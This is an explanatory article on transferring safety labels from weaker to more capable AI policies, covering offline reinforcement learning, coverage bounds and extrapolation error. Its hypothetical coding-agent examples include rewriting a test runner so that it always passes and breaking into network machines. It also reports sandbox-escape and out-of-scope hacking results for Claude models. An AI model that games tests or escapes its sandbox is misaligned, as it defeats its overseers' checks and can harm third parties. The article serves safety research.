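# Transferring Safety Labels from Weaker to More Capable Policies

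## What are safety labels, and why would they come from a weaker system?

A safety label is a judgement about something an AI system did. It may mark an answer as safe or unsafe, score how unsafe a movement was, or record which of two responses would do more harm. Developers use these labels to train systems to avoid harmful behaviour and to build monitors that detect it. The labels nearly always describe an existing system, but developers often want to make a newer, more capable one safe. Transferring safety labels means using judgements about the older system's behaviour to train or monitor the newer one. The newer system may do things the older one never did, and no label covers those.

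### Policies, states and actions

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its actions. A state is the situation the system faces, and an action is what it does there. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define a policy, written π(a|s), as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of a policy from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory is the record of the episode's states and actions.

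For a robot arm, the state is the positions of its joints and the objects around it, an action is a small motor command, and an episode might be one attempt to put a cup on a shelf.

In a chat model, an action can be either a single word fragment or the whole response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the whole-response version the "bandit" view, in which each response is one action and gets one score. This view is natural for safety labels because people usually judge whole answers, and the state is then the conversation so far. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, notes that under this view a single question and answer is a one-step problem, but a task with many turns has real changes of state between turns.

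A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands, such as opening a file, running the tests or installing a package. The state includes every file and process on the machine, but the model's input contains only part of it. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training such agents, treats the model's entire output from one call as a single action. For a coding agent, this is typically one command.

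The weak policy is the less capable system whose behaviour developers recorded and labelled. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of past records, call it the behaviour policy. The strong policy, or target policy, is the more capable system that developers want to use the labels on. "Weak" refers only to capability, so a weak policy can be quite safe, sometimes because it is not capable enough to do much damage.

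### The forms a label takes

The simplest label marks an answer as safe or unsafe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of the same name with such labels on about 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. Unsafe pairs also have harm categories, from a list of 19, and one of three severity levels, from minor harm that a person recovers from without outside help to widespread harm with lasting effects. Three small models from the Llama family, Alpaca-1, Alpaca2-7B and Alpaca3-8B, wrote the answers. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) A much larger model from the same family, Alpaca3-70B, wrote most of the questions but none of the answers.

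A preference pair instead records a comparison between two responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced the dataset that researchers now call HH-RLHF. For its harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, saw two candidate responses at each turn, and picked the more harmful one. Nearly all of those responses came from a single 52B model from the AI company Anthropic. The model behaved much like a plain language model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues. Because each label records only which response the crowdworker judged more harmful, it doesn't show whether both responses were harmful, or neither.

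In robotics and driving, a safety label is usually a numeric cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected DSRL, a dataset of over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. The trajectories came from controllers, not language models, which the team had trained with safety-focused algorithms under a range of cost limits. Each step has a cost, and a policy counts as safe if its expected total cost over an episode stays under a chosen limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes examples from these tasks in which a robot incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed threshold or leaves a safe region.

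Finally, a model's refusal can serve as a label, since it implies that the request should be refused. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a refusal for each. They used the refusal as the good answer and the most unsafe of the original Alpaca answers as the bad one. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs, though neither model had written any of the answers.

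Researchers convert safety labels from one form to another. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training for language models, turns the safe and unsafe labels of a smaller PKU-SafeRLHF release into preference pairs. Ji and colleagues converted such labels into numbers by training a cost model that takes a question x and an answer y and returns a score C(y, x). They set s to +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, and trained the model to minimize −log σ(s·C(y, x)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The model also returns a score for an answer unlike anything in its training data, and one can't tell from the score alone that the answer is unfamiliar.

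### Why the labelled system is usually the weaker one

Often the stronger system does not exist yet when the labels are collected. Bai and colleagues had only the 52B model described above when their project began, and it supplied 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons. Another 2,000 came from a variant that drafted several responses, most often 16, and used a scoring model to choose among them. For about the last five weeks of data collection, the team gave crowdworkers newly trained models, updated roughly every week. These better models supplied 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but none for harmlessness. The final assistants therefore learned harmlessness entirely from judgements of earlier models' responses, although the team was well aware of the problem and argued for collecting fresh data as models improved.

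The more ordinary reason is cost. Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF and deliberately chose small models. They acknowledge that larger models perform better, but training those with human feedback takes far more hardware, whereas a 7B or 8B model fits on one machine with eight graphics processors. They also wanted models whose training data was open to inspection. Repeating such an effort for each new model is rarely practical. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that collecting the whole dataset again after every change of policy is prohibitively expensive in the real world.

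So old labels stay in use for years. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses HH-RLHF to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a model released three years after the data. Qwen3-8B-Base has less than a sixth as many parameters as the model that wrote most of the harmlessness responses, but it is probably more capable, so size alone is a poor guide to which policy is weaker.

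Observing a strong system's unsafe behavior is also dangerous, because it requires letting the system act. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with a fully trained policy and would not consider using a partly trained one. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds industrial control, where trial and error could wreck expensive equipment, and driving, where it could injure other road users. Simulators avoid this danger, which is how Liu and colleagues could record so many unsafe episodes. A sealed test environment offers similar protection when testing a coding agent, but it shows only the consequences that its builders thought to reproduce.

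### Three ways in which correct labels fall short

Suppose developers have recorded a weak coding agent on thousands of tasks, and experts have labelled every command correctly. Coverage is how well those records represent the situations and actions that a strong agent will produce, and it can be measured formally. Even when every label is correct, the strong agent can take actions that aren't in the records, reach situations the weak agent never reached, or get different results from the same action.

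The plainest case is a new action in a familiar situation. Suppose both agents encounter a failing test. The weak agent either edits the function or runs the test again, and experts have labelled both actions. The strong agent rewrites the test runner so that it reports success whatever the code does. The records contain this situation hundreds of times but never this action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this as the basic difficulty of learning from another policy's data, because without any record of the action in that state, its outcome can't be predicted.

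A more capable agent reaches new situations because it gets further through a task. The weak agent rarely manages to build the software, so its records stop there. The strong agent finishes the build, moves on to deployment, and now has the password to a live customer database. Even routine commands lack labels here, because nobody has seen any command run in this situation. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* treats this shift as unavoidable, because a policy must behave differently to outperform the one in the data, and so must visit different states.

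In HH-RLHF, the conversation continued after each comparison from the response the crowdworker had picked, which in the harmlessness part was the more harmful one. Later turns in those conversations therefore follow bad behaviour that a well-trained successor would rarely produce. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train models that were both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to collect conversations that move in a beneficial direction.

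The same action can also have different consequences for different agents. For example, a weak agent and a strong agent might both run a command that lists the other machines on the company network. The weak agent does nothing with the list, so an expert who judges by results marks the command safe, but the strong agent uses the list to break into one of those machines. Labels can also be too cautious for the stronger agent. Starting a database upgrade is unsafe if the agent tends to abandon it halfway, but safe if the agent reliably completes it. The label depends on the agent because an action's value, as Levine and colleagues define it, includes everything the policy does afterwards. A penalty for exceeding a speed limit on one step holds for any policy that makes the same movement from the same state, whereas a label based on where an action leads holds only for policies that continue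 in a similar way.

Agents face all of these problems, but a chat model that answers one question and stops has no later steps. Its main risk is giving a kind of answer that the weak model never wrote, though users may also bring new questions to a better model.

### A weak source is not a weak labeller

So far the labels have been correct, and only the behaviour came from a weaker system. A weak labeller is a human or model judge who is less capable than the system being trained. Suppose the strong coding agent submits a 2,000-line change with a well-hidden flaw, and a junior reviewer approves it. Coverage is perfect because the label applies to the strong agent's own action, but the label is wrong.

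Even if every label on a weaker system's behaviour is correct, the labels can miss states that a more capable policy reaches, and the policy may make many more mistakes as a result. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about imitation. A learner is given the best action for every state in a set of records, which is far more information than a safety label provides, but it still errs on a small fraction ε of such states. Over an episode of H steps, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner instead receives equally good labels on the states that its own policy visits, the bound grows with Hε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring constants. The first bound is larger because a single mistake can take the learner into states missing from the records, where it may keep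 making mistakes until the episode ends. Both are worst-case bounds, so the learner may do better in practice.

If a judge evaluates a strong policy's behaviour poorly, its labels will contain errors that more data from that policy does not remove. Human judges are not fully reliable either. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on which response was better only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

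Liu and colleagues' software includes filters that imitate either kind of damage. One deletes trajectories within a chosen range of reward and cost, which leaves a gap in the data. Another relabels some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and raises their recorded rewards, which introduces errors that could lead a learner to behave hazardously.

A gap in coverage can lead to a wrong label when the judge is itself a model that learned from weak behaviour. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model, which scores responses, on comparisons between model-written text. They then gave it two responses written by people: an honest admission of not knowing how US presidential elections work, and a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The model strongly favoured the fluent explanation, and the team suspects this was because human-written text lay outside its training data. However, Ji and colleagues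 tested their scoring models on answers from several systems outside the training data and report close agreement with human evaluators.

Offline reinforcement learning studies weak sources: what a learner can do with another policy's records, generally taking the rewards and costs in them as correct. Weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues began studying at OpenAI, is mostly about weak labellers. A strong model trains on a weaker model's judgements, in the hope that it will end up better than its teacher. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) kept the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, replaced the human judgements on a third of the pairs with those of a weak model, and trained a strong model on the result. The "weak model" in this study is therefore a labeller, not the source that a reader familiar with offline reinforcement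 learning might expect. Coverage still matters, because the paper's theoretical limit on the strong model's error is an average over responses that the weak model would write, and it gives no assurance about responses that only the strong model would write.

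## How far apart are the actions of a weak and a strong system?

When developers train a safety classifier on a weak policy's labelled actions, they usually test it on more actions from the same policy. The resulting error rate is an average that depends mostly on the actions the weak policy takes most often. A strong policy takes the same actions at different rates, so the classifier can do much worse on the strong policy's actions. How much worse depends on how far apart the two policies are, which can be measured in several standard ways.

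### Support and density ratios

In a given state, the weak policy takes action a with probability W(a), and the strong policy takes it with probability S(a). The density ratio, r(a) = S(a)/W(a), is how many times as often the strong policy takes the action. Its largest value over all actions, C, is the simplest concentrability coefficient. (This C is unrelated to the cost model C(y, x) above.) A policy's support is the set of actions it takes with nonzero probability. If the strong policy ever takes an action outside the weak policy's support, C is infinite.

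Suppose now that the weak coding agent with the failing test does occasionally rewrite the test runner. A classifier wrongly labels this action as safe but labels the other three correctly.

| Action | Weak policy | Strong policy | Density ratio | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the function | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | right |
| Run the test again | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | right |
| Change a configuration file | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.2 | right |
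| Rewrite the test runner | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | wrong |

The classifier errs on 1% of the weak agent's actions, a rate most developers would accept, but on 40% of the strong agent's actions.

### Two bounds on the strong policy's error

Let e(a) be 1 if the classifier is wrong about action a and 0 if it is right. The error rate on weak data is the sum of W(a)e(a) over all actions, and the error rate on the strong policy is the sum of S(a)e(a). Since S(a) = r(a)W(a), the second sum equals the sum of r(a)W(a)e(a). No ratio is larger than C, so putting C in place of every r(a) can only raise the total:

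strong-policy error ≤ C × weak-policy error

In the example, the bound is 40 × 1% = 40%, which is exactly the true error rate on the strong system's actions, because the classifier's only mistake is on the action with the largest ratio. If the classifier were wrong only about the configuration file, its error rate would be 9% on the weak system's actions and 20% on the strong system's. The bound would then be 360%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

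C has the further drawback that a single action determines it, however rare. Suppose the strong policy took some fifth action once in a million steps and the weak policy took it once in a billion. C would jump to 1,000, though the action would hardly affect anyone's error rate. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is less sensitive to such cases because it averages over actions. It is the sum of W(a)(r(a) − 1)². Multiplying out the square, and using the fact that each policy's probabilities add up to one, gives

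1 + χ² = the sum of W(a)r(a)²

This is also the average density ratio over the strong policy's own actions. In the four-action example it is 16.6, and the test runner contributes 16 of that. The once-in-a-million action would add only 0.001.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the sum of the products of two lists of numbers is at most the square root of the product of their sums of squares. Applied to √W(a)·r(a) and √W(a)·e(a), it gives the second bound:

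strong-policy error ≤ √[(1 + χ²) × mean squared error on weak data]

With right-or-wrong labels the mean squared error is just the error rate, so the bound is √(16.6 × 0.01), or about 41%. The second bound has a bigger advantage with numeric labels. If a cost model's predictions are off by 0.01 on every action, its average error on the strong policy is also 0.01. The first bound allows 0.40 and the second only 0.041, because squaring makes small, evenly spread errors count for little. (Conservative Q-learning, an offline method discussed later, has a penalty of the same chi-squared form.)

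Both bounds extend to new situations if W and S give the joint probability of a state and an action. If the weak agent reaches the deployment stage in one episode out of 200 and the strong agent in one out of two, the ratio for that stage is 100 before either agent chooses a command. But the bounds also assume that the correct label for an action is the same for both policies. If it differs, as it did for the command that lists the machines on a network, e(a) changes and the bounds can fail even where the density ratio is 1.

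### When the weak policy never takes the action

If the weak agent rewrites the test runner with probability 0.01, the problem is too few examples. A developer who labels 100 of the agent's actions in this state has a 37% chance of seeing no rewrites, and might then measure a classifier error of zero. Labelling 1,000 actions would turn up about ten rewrites, which may be enough to correct the classifier.

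If the weak agent never takes an action, labelling more of its records does not help determine whether that action is safe. Suppose the weak agent never rewrites the test runner, while the strong agent does so 40% of the time. Imagine two worlds that are identical except that rewriting the test runner is safe in one (perhaps because the runner is a scratch copy that nobody relies on) and unsafe in the other. The weak agent's records and the experts' labels have the same distribution in both worlds, because the experts never see the action. Any learning method must therefore treat the action the same way in both. If it always gives the action the same label, it will mislabel 40% of the strong agent's actions in one of the worlds. If it guesses at random, its expected error from this action alone is still at least 20% in one of the worlds, whatever odds it uses.

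This argument holds for every algorithm, model size and quantity of weak data. Avoiding it requires something from outside the records. One might assume that harm depends on features the labelled actions share, so that tampering with a test runner should resemble other tampering the experts have marked unsafe. This is often reasonable, and a large language model has extensive background knowledge to support it, but there is no way to confirm it from the weak agent's records. One could also treat every unfamiliar action as unsafe. That is right in the second world, but in the first it forbids a harmless action that makes up 40% of the strong agent's behaviour.

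Language models rarely give any word a probability of exactly zero, because the function that produces their probabilities always returns positive numbers. Some common sampling settings do drop the least likely words. Even without those settings, an action with a probability of one in 10²⁰ will never turn up in any dataset, so it is effectively outside the support.

### How the gap grows with length

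Suppose an episode contains ten failing tests, and each agent chooses independently each time with the probabilities in the table. The weak agent then rewrites a test runner at least once in about 10% of episodes, and the strong agent in 99.4%. The agents already differ a lot at a single step, and over a whole episode their behavior barely overlaps.

For text, the convenient measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the strong policy's own actions. It is calculated as the sum of S(a) ln r(a) and measured in nats. In the four-action example, it is 1.33 nats, but swapping the weak and strong policies gives 0.67 nats. If the weak agent never uses the test runner, the divergence becomes infinite in the original order but stays finite, at 0.73 nats, in the swapped order. A developer who computes it in the wrong order may therefore miss a complete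 gap in support.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over the text that the strong model generates. If the divergence is 0.05 nats per token, which would be a small difference between two models, it adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. The geometric mean of the density ratio over the strong model's responses is then e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. C can grow just as fast. If the ratio can reach 1.05 at every token, it can reach about 1.5 × 10²¹ over the same 1,000 tokens.

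Developers can estimate this divergence without any safety labels. They draw responses from the strong model, compute each one's log-probability under both models, and average the difference. This requires the weak model's probabilities, which may be hard to get if the model is old or belongs to another company. Averaging the ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's over the same samples estimates 1 + χ², but this estimate is much less stable because a few responses with enormous ratios can dominate the average.

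Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation, also provides a measure of overlap between two models. A small model proposes each token, and a larger one accepts it with probability r(a), or with certainty if r(a) is above 1. The average acceptance rate equals the overlap, which is the sum over tokens of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. In the four-action example, the overlap is 50%. Multiplying these rates across steps gives only a lower bound on the overlap for a whole response. Over two independent steps of the example, the product is 25% but the true overlap is 32%, because a choice that the strong policy favours can offset one that the weak policy favours. With an illustrative acceptance rate of 90% after every prefix, the product over 1,000 tokens is around 10⁻⁴⁶, though the real overlap could be far higher. Engineers often train the small model specifically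 to imitate the large one, so acceptance rates may overstate the overlap for an older model that supplied labelled data but had no such training.

### Different wording, same behaviour

Most differences in wording don't matter for safety, so the enormous numbers above, which come from raw text probabilities, overstate the gap, probably by a great deal for long responses. Suppose the weak model always refuses with "I can't help with that" and the strong model with "I'm unable to help with that". Their output distributions don't overlap, so C is infinite, even though the models behave identically and no sensible safety label would distinguish the two responses. If one groups responses by what they do and compares the probabilities of the groups, every measure above stays the same or falls.

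However, the bounds hold for groups of actions only if the classifier's error rate is the same for every action in a group. Suppose a developer groups changing a configuration file and rewriting the test runner together as "editing a supporting file". The weak agent does this 10% of the time and the strong agent 60%, so C falls from 40 to 6. The upper bound on the classifier's error on the strong agent is now 6%, but the true error is still 40%, because the classifier's error rate differs between the two actions.

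Deciding which actions are equivalent for safety is thus itself a safety judgement, and it is hardest for unfamiliar actions. A classifier may also react to wording when it shouldn't, which is one reason detectors built on one model's text can fail on another's. For most pairs of models, the real distance must lie between the two calculations, because text-level divergence overstates it and a comparison of broad categories can greatly understate it.

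### Testing a model on responses it did not write

The same gap affects safety evaluation, even if every label is correct. If rewriting the test runner is the only unsafe action in the example, an audit of the weak agent's records would find that 1% of actions are unsafe, while the strong agent would act unsafely 40% of the time.

Many safety benchmarks give a language model a prompt and two ready-made responses and check which it prefers. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) calls this off-policy evaluation and contrasts it with on-policy evaluation, in which the model writes its own response. Written principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" often conflict or leave a case open, so a model has to choose whether to refuse, ask a clarifying question or give a limited answer. Razeghi argues that a test with fixed responses can't measure how often the model makes each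 choice, or detect problems that build up over a conversation through the model's own earlier replies.

Razeghi bounds the difference between the two evaluations using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. If the loss, a score for how bad a response is, lies between 0 and L, then

|on-policy risk − off-policy risk| ≤ 2L × total variation

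In the four-action example, the total variation is 0.50, so with L = 1 the bound is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. The factor of two is needed only if the loss can be negative. For losses between 0 and L, the difference is at most L times the total variation. That limit is 50 points here, and the true difference is 39.

Unlike C, total variation is never more than 1. If the weak agent never touches the test runner, total variation is 0.51, so a classifier's error on the strong agent can exceed its error on the weak one by at most 51 percentage points. Because this amount is added to the weak error rather than multiplied by it, the bound allows a 51% error on the strong agent even for a classifier with no errors on weak data. The true maximum for such a classifier is 40%, because it can be wrong only about actions that touch the test runner.

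Razeghi also proves that the worst-case difference over all possible losses is zero only if the two distributions are the same. This condition is stricter than a developer usually needs, because a developer usually cares about one particular loss. If that loss ignores wording, the difference can be zero even for two models that have almost no sentences in common. The analysis also assumes that both evaluations use the same distribution of prompts, and Razeghi regards HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF as meeting this condition automatically because they hold each prompt fixed. But in a conversation, the prompt includes the model's earlier replies, so a new model would produce different conversations from those in HH-RLHF, and the bound omits this part of the gap.

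### Does capability predict unsafe actions?

The mathematics shows how large the gap could be, but its size for real systems has to be measured. The evidence so far doesn't support any simple rule for predicting it, such as one based on capability, though developers would find such a rule very convenient.

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, in two simulators. LIBERO has 40 tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa365 has 50 kitchen tasks that are generally more complex. Each model attempted each task 50 times. Software monitors checked every run against ten safety rules, such as keeping a stable grip until release or not touching a clean bowl after raw food. A more successful model gets further through a task and so has more chances to break a rule, so the paper reports violations per occasion on which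 a rule came into force.

On LIBERO, the policies that completed more tasks were also safer, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66, so the more successful policies tended to break rules more often per opportunity. Huang and colleagues conclude that capability and safety are separate, and that the most capable policies can be the least safe on complex tasks. The second conclusion is based on only five policies, and the correlation is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to nearly +1, so the RoboCasa365 results are compatible with capable policies being safer. Still, the two benchmarks show that a strong relationship in one setting is no reason to expect it in another.

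The policies in the same study also failed in different ways. OpenVLA had the worst collision record, whereas the violations of π₀ and π₀.₅ were concentrated in failures to get objects or liquids into the intended container. Labels on OpenVLA's mistakes would therefore include relatively few examples of the mistakes π₀ tends to make, whichever of the two is more capable. Violations per opportunity rose from about 0.03 on the shortest kitchen tasks to 0.075 on the longest. Failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times the risk of successful ones. In plating and serving tasks, however, successful runs had a higher violation rate (about 0.10) than all runs together (about 0.06), which suggests that some robots reached the goal through unsafe contact.

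The study has three limits for this purpose. It ran entirely in simulation, where the monitors had the exact position of every object. The monitors can only count violations of rules written beforehand, so a strong policy that did harm in an entirely new way might get a perfect score. Dividing the count by the number of opportunities also leaves out the extra risky situations that a strong policy reaches.

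Anthropic tested language-model agents in deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for the later Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

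Across these models, this kind of unsafe action became about a twelfth as common even though capability went up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every cybersecurity evaluation in the document. Pogorelec notes that in a test with 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 81.3%. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked.

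*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that is probably the source of the sandbox figures. Siren gives a model a routine task in an insecure sandbox and places something useful for the task outside it. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they then behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can do more serious things once outside. Capability therefore widens the range of actions open to a model, while its training and instructions affect which of them it takes. Simple measures at deployment cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. Because the same trained model can behave so differently, labels collected under one set of instructions and tools may cover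 it poorly under another.

There are two reasons for caution about the low recent rates. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The scenarios also test for only one kind of unsafe action, which the developers already had in mind, and tests sometimes reveal others. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

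The sandbox rates can be read as density ratios for one broad category of action. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, the ratio for using outside credentials or files is 3.1/39, or about 0.08. By that measure, a developer who had labelled Mythos 5's behaviour would have plenty of examples for judging its successor. From Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5, the ratio would be about 12. But the category is as coarse as "editing a supporting file". If Mythos 5.2's remaining cases involve methods that Mythos 5 never used, the ratio for those methods is infinite, and the drop from 39% to 3.1% would not show it. A developer would have to compare the newer model's actions with the older model's records to find out.

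## Why do learned values fail on actions missing from the data?

A learned value predicts the total reward or harm that will follow an action, perhaps many steps later. The standard training method uses the system's own predictions about later actions. If some of those actions are missing from the data, errors about them can spread to actions that the data covers well. A safety classifier that judges one action at a time can also mislabel an unfamiliar action, but that mistake doesn't affect its labels for other actions.

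### How Q-learning works

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the predicted total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its full amount, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37%.

One could estimate Q-values by waiting for each episode to end and adding up the rewards. Q-learning instead uses a relationship that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Each record lists a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. From these the learner computes a target,

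target = r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards it. This step is a Bellman update. The largest Q-value stands in for everything that happens after s′, on the assumption that the agent will take the best action there. Because that value is itself an estimate, researchers say that the method bootstraps.

*Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a corridor of three squares and an exit at each end. Only the right exit gives a reward, which is 1. All Q-values start at 0, and γ is 0.9. In the first episode the agent eventually leaves by the right exit, so the value of moving right from the nearest square becomes 1. In the second episode the same move from the middle square gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third episode the move from the farthest square gets 0.81. The reward's effect spreads back one square per episode, and errors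 spread back in the same way.

The update does not depend on which policy chose the action a, so Q-learning can in principle use records from any policy. Its estimates converge to the right values if the learner keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and action and keeps receiving new records of each one. A fixed set of records from a weak policy does not meet the second condition.

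### Where the missing action enters

Each record contains a next state, and the target uses the largest value among all actions possible in that state, including actions the weak policy never took. In a table, the entry for a missing action keeps its starting value, but a neural network returns a number for any action, based on whatever recorded examples happen to resemble it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

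Their paper has a small example with two states and two actions, A and B. The only reward is 1, for taking B in the first state. The best policy takes B in the first state, which leads to the second, and then A, which leads back. The records contain only this behaviour. Because each action appears in only one state, a learner that averages over similar records gives each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.99, the values are 50.3 for B and 49.7 for A. Each value is correct in the state where the records show that action. But the learner, despite seeing only optimal behaviour, learns the bad policy of choosing B in both states, even though B gives no reward in the second.

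Fujimoto and colleagues name three causes of extrapolation error:

- **Absent data.** The records contain nothing close to the action, so the network's estimate can be arbitrarily bad.
- **Model bias.** The records contain the action but misrepresent its results. If a command crashes a server once in 100 uses, 20 recorded uses have an 82% chance of showing no crash at all.
- **Training mismatch.** The network fits common actions most closely because they make up most of its training data, whereas the new policy may favour rare ones. Giving rare actions more weight, in line with their density ratios, can help, but not if the records lack the action altogether.

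They also give an exact formula for the error when the number of states and actions is finite. Let ε(s, a) be the true value of an action minus the value learned from the records. Let p(s′) be the true probability that the action leads to s′, and p_B(s′) the frequency with which it does so in the records. Then

ε(s, a) = Σ [p(s′) − p_B(s′)] × [r + γV_B(s′)] + γ Σ p(s′) × ε(s′)

Both sums run over next states. V_B(s′) is the learned value of the next state, and ε(s′) is the average error over the actions the new policy would take there. The first sum is the error from this step, which arises because the records misrepresent where the action leads. The second is the error carried back from later steps. If every step adds an error of δ in the same direction, the total is δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

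### Choosing the best-looking action

When a learner takes the largest of several estimated values, errors in different directions don't cancel out. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, because the learner picks the action with the most positive error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces this figure from work by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. With three actions the average is 0.85, and with two it is 0.56.

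Bellman updates can compound this bias. In a long chain of states with no rewards, where each state has ten actions that all lead to the next state, the true value of every action is 0. If each round of updates adds fresh errors of the same size and the discount is 0.99, the highest estimate in a state averages 1.54 after one round, about 15 after ten and about 98 after a hundred, and eventually levels off at 154.

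This problem is usually less severe in practice. If one action is much better than the rest, the learner will tend to pick it regardless of the errors. Errors also do less damage when they are correlated. Ben-Haim includes a case with two equally good actions whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the better-looking action is overvalued on average. The bias disappears if the errors always match. A network's errors on similar actions probably match to some extent.

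A standard remedy, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the best action and another to score it, so that an overestimate in the first set does not affect the score. This works well when the errors in the two sets are unrelated, but two networks trained on the same records may well overvalue the same action missing from those records.

For harm, the bias is in the opposite direction, because a policy that minimises predicted harm tends to select actions whose harm the predictor underestimates. Suppose ten actions each have a true harm of 5, the limit is 4, and the errors are as before. The lowest prediction averages 3.46, so the policy will usually appear to respect the limit even though every action breaks it. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same argument for learned costs and adds that bootstrapping can cause the error to accumulate. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual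 Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of underestimation made a family of safety-focused methods exceed their limits.

### Three experiments with a simulated robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested ordinary value learning on fixed data in Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot. Its motor commands vary continuously, so a learner can't compare the Q-values of every action. The team used DDPG, which trains a second network to output the action with the highest Q-value. In each experiment, one DDPG agent controlled the robot and supplied the data, and another learned from those data without adding its own experience.

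In the "final buffer" experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its movements, and the second then learned from the complete record. The second agent's value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed significantly worse than the first, even though the noise should have given the record broad coverage.

In the most striking experiment, "concurrent", both agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm, on the same records, yet the second agent did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the first agent's stayed stable. The important difference is that the first agent acted on its own mistakes. When it overvalued an action, it tried the action, recorded a worse result than it had predicted and lowered its estimate. The second agent overvalued different actions, which neither agent tried, so those estimates weren't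 corrected.

In the "imitation" experiment, the data came from a fully trained expert. The second agent soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn the task. Expert data contains few examples of bad actions, so an agent trained on it gets little evidence that those actions have low value. Data from a very safe weak policy may have the same drawback, since it contains hardly any unsafe behaviour.

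### Failure without bootstrapping

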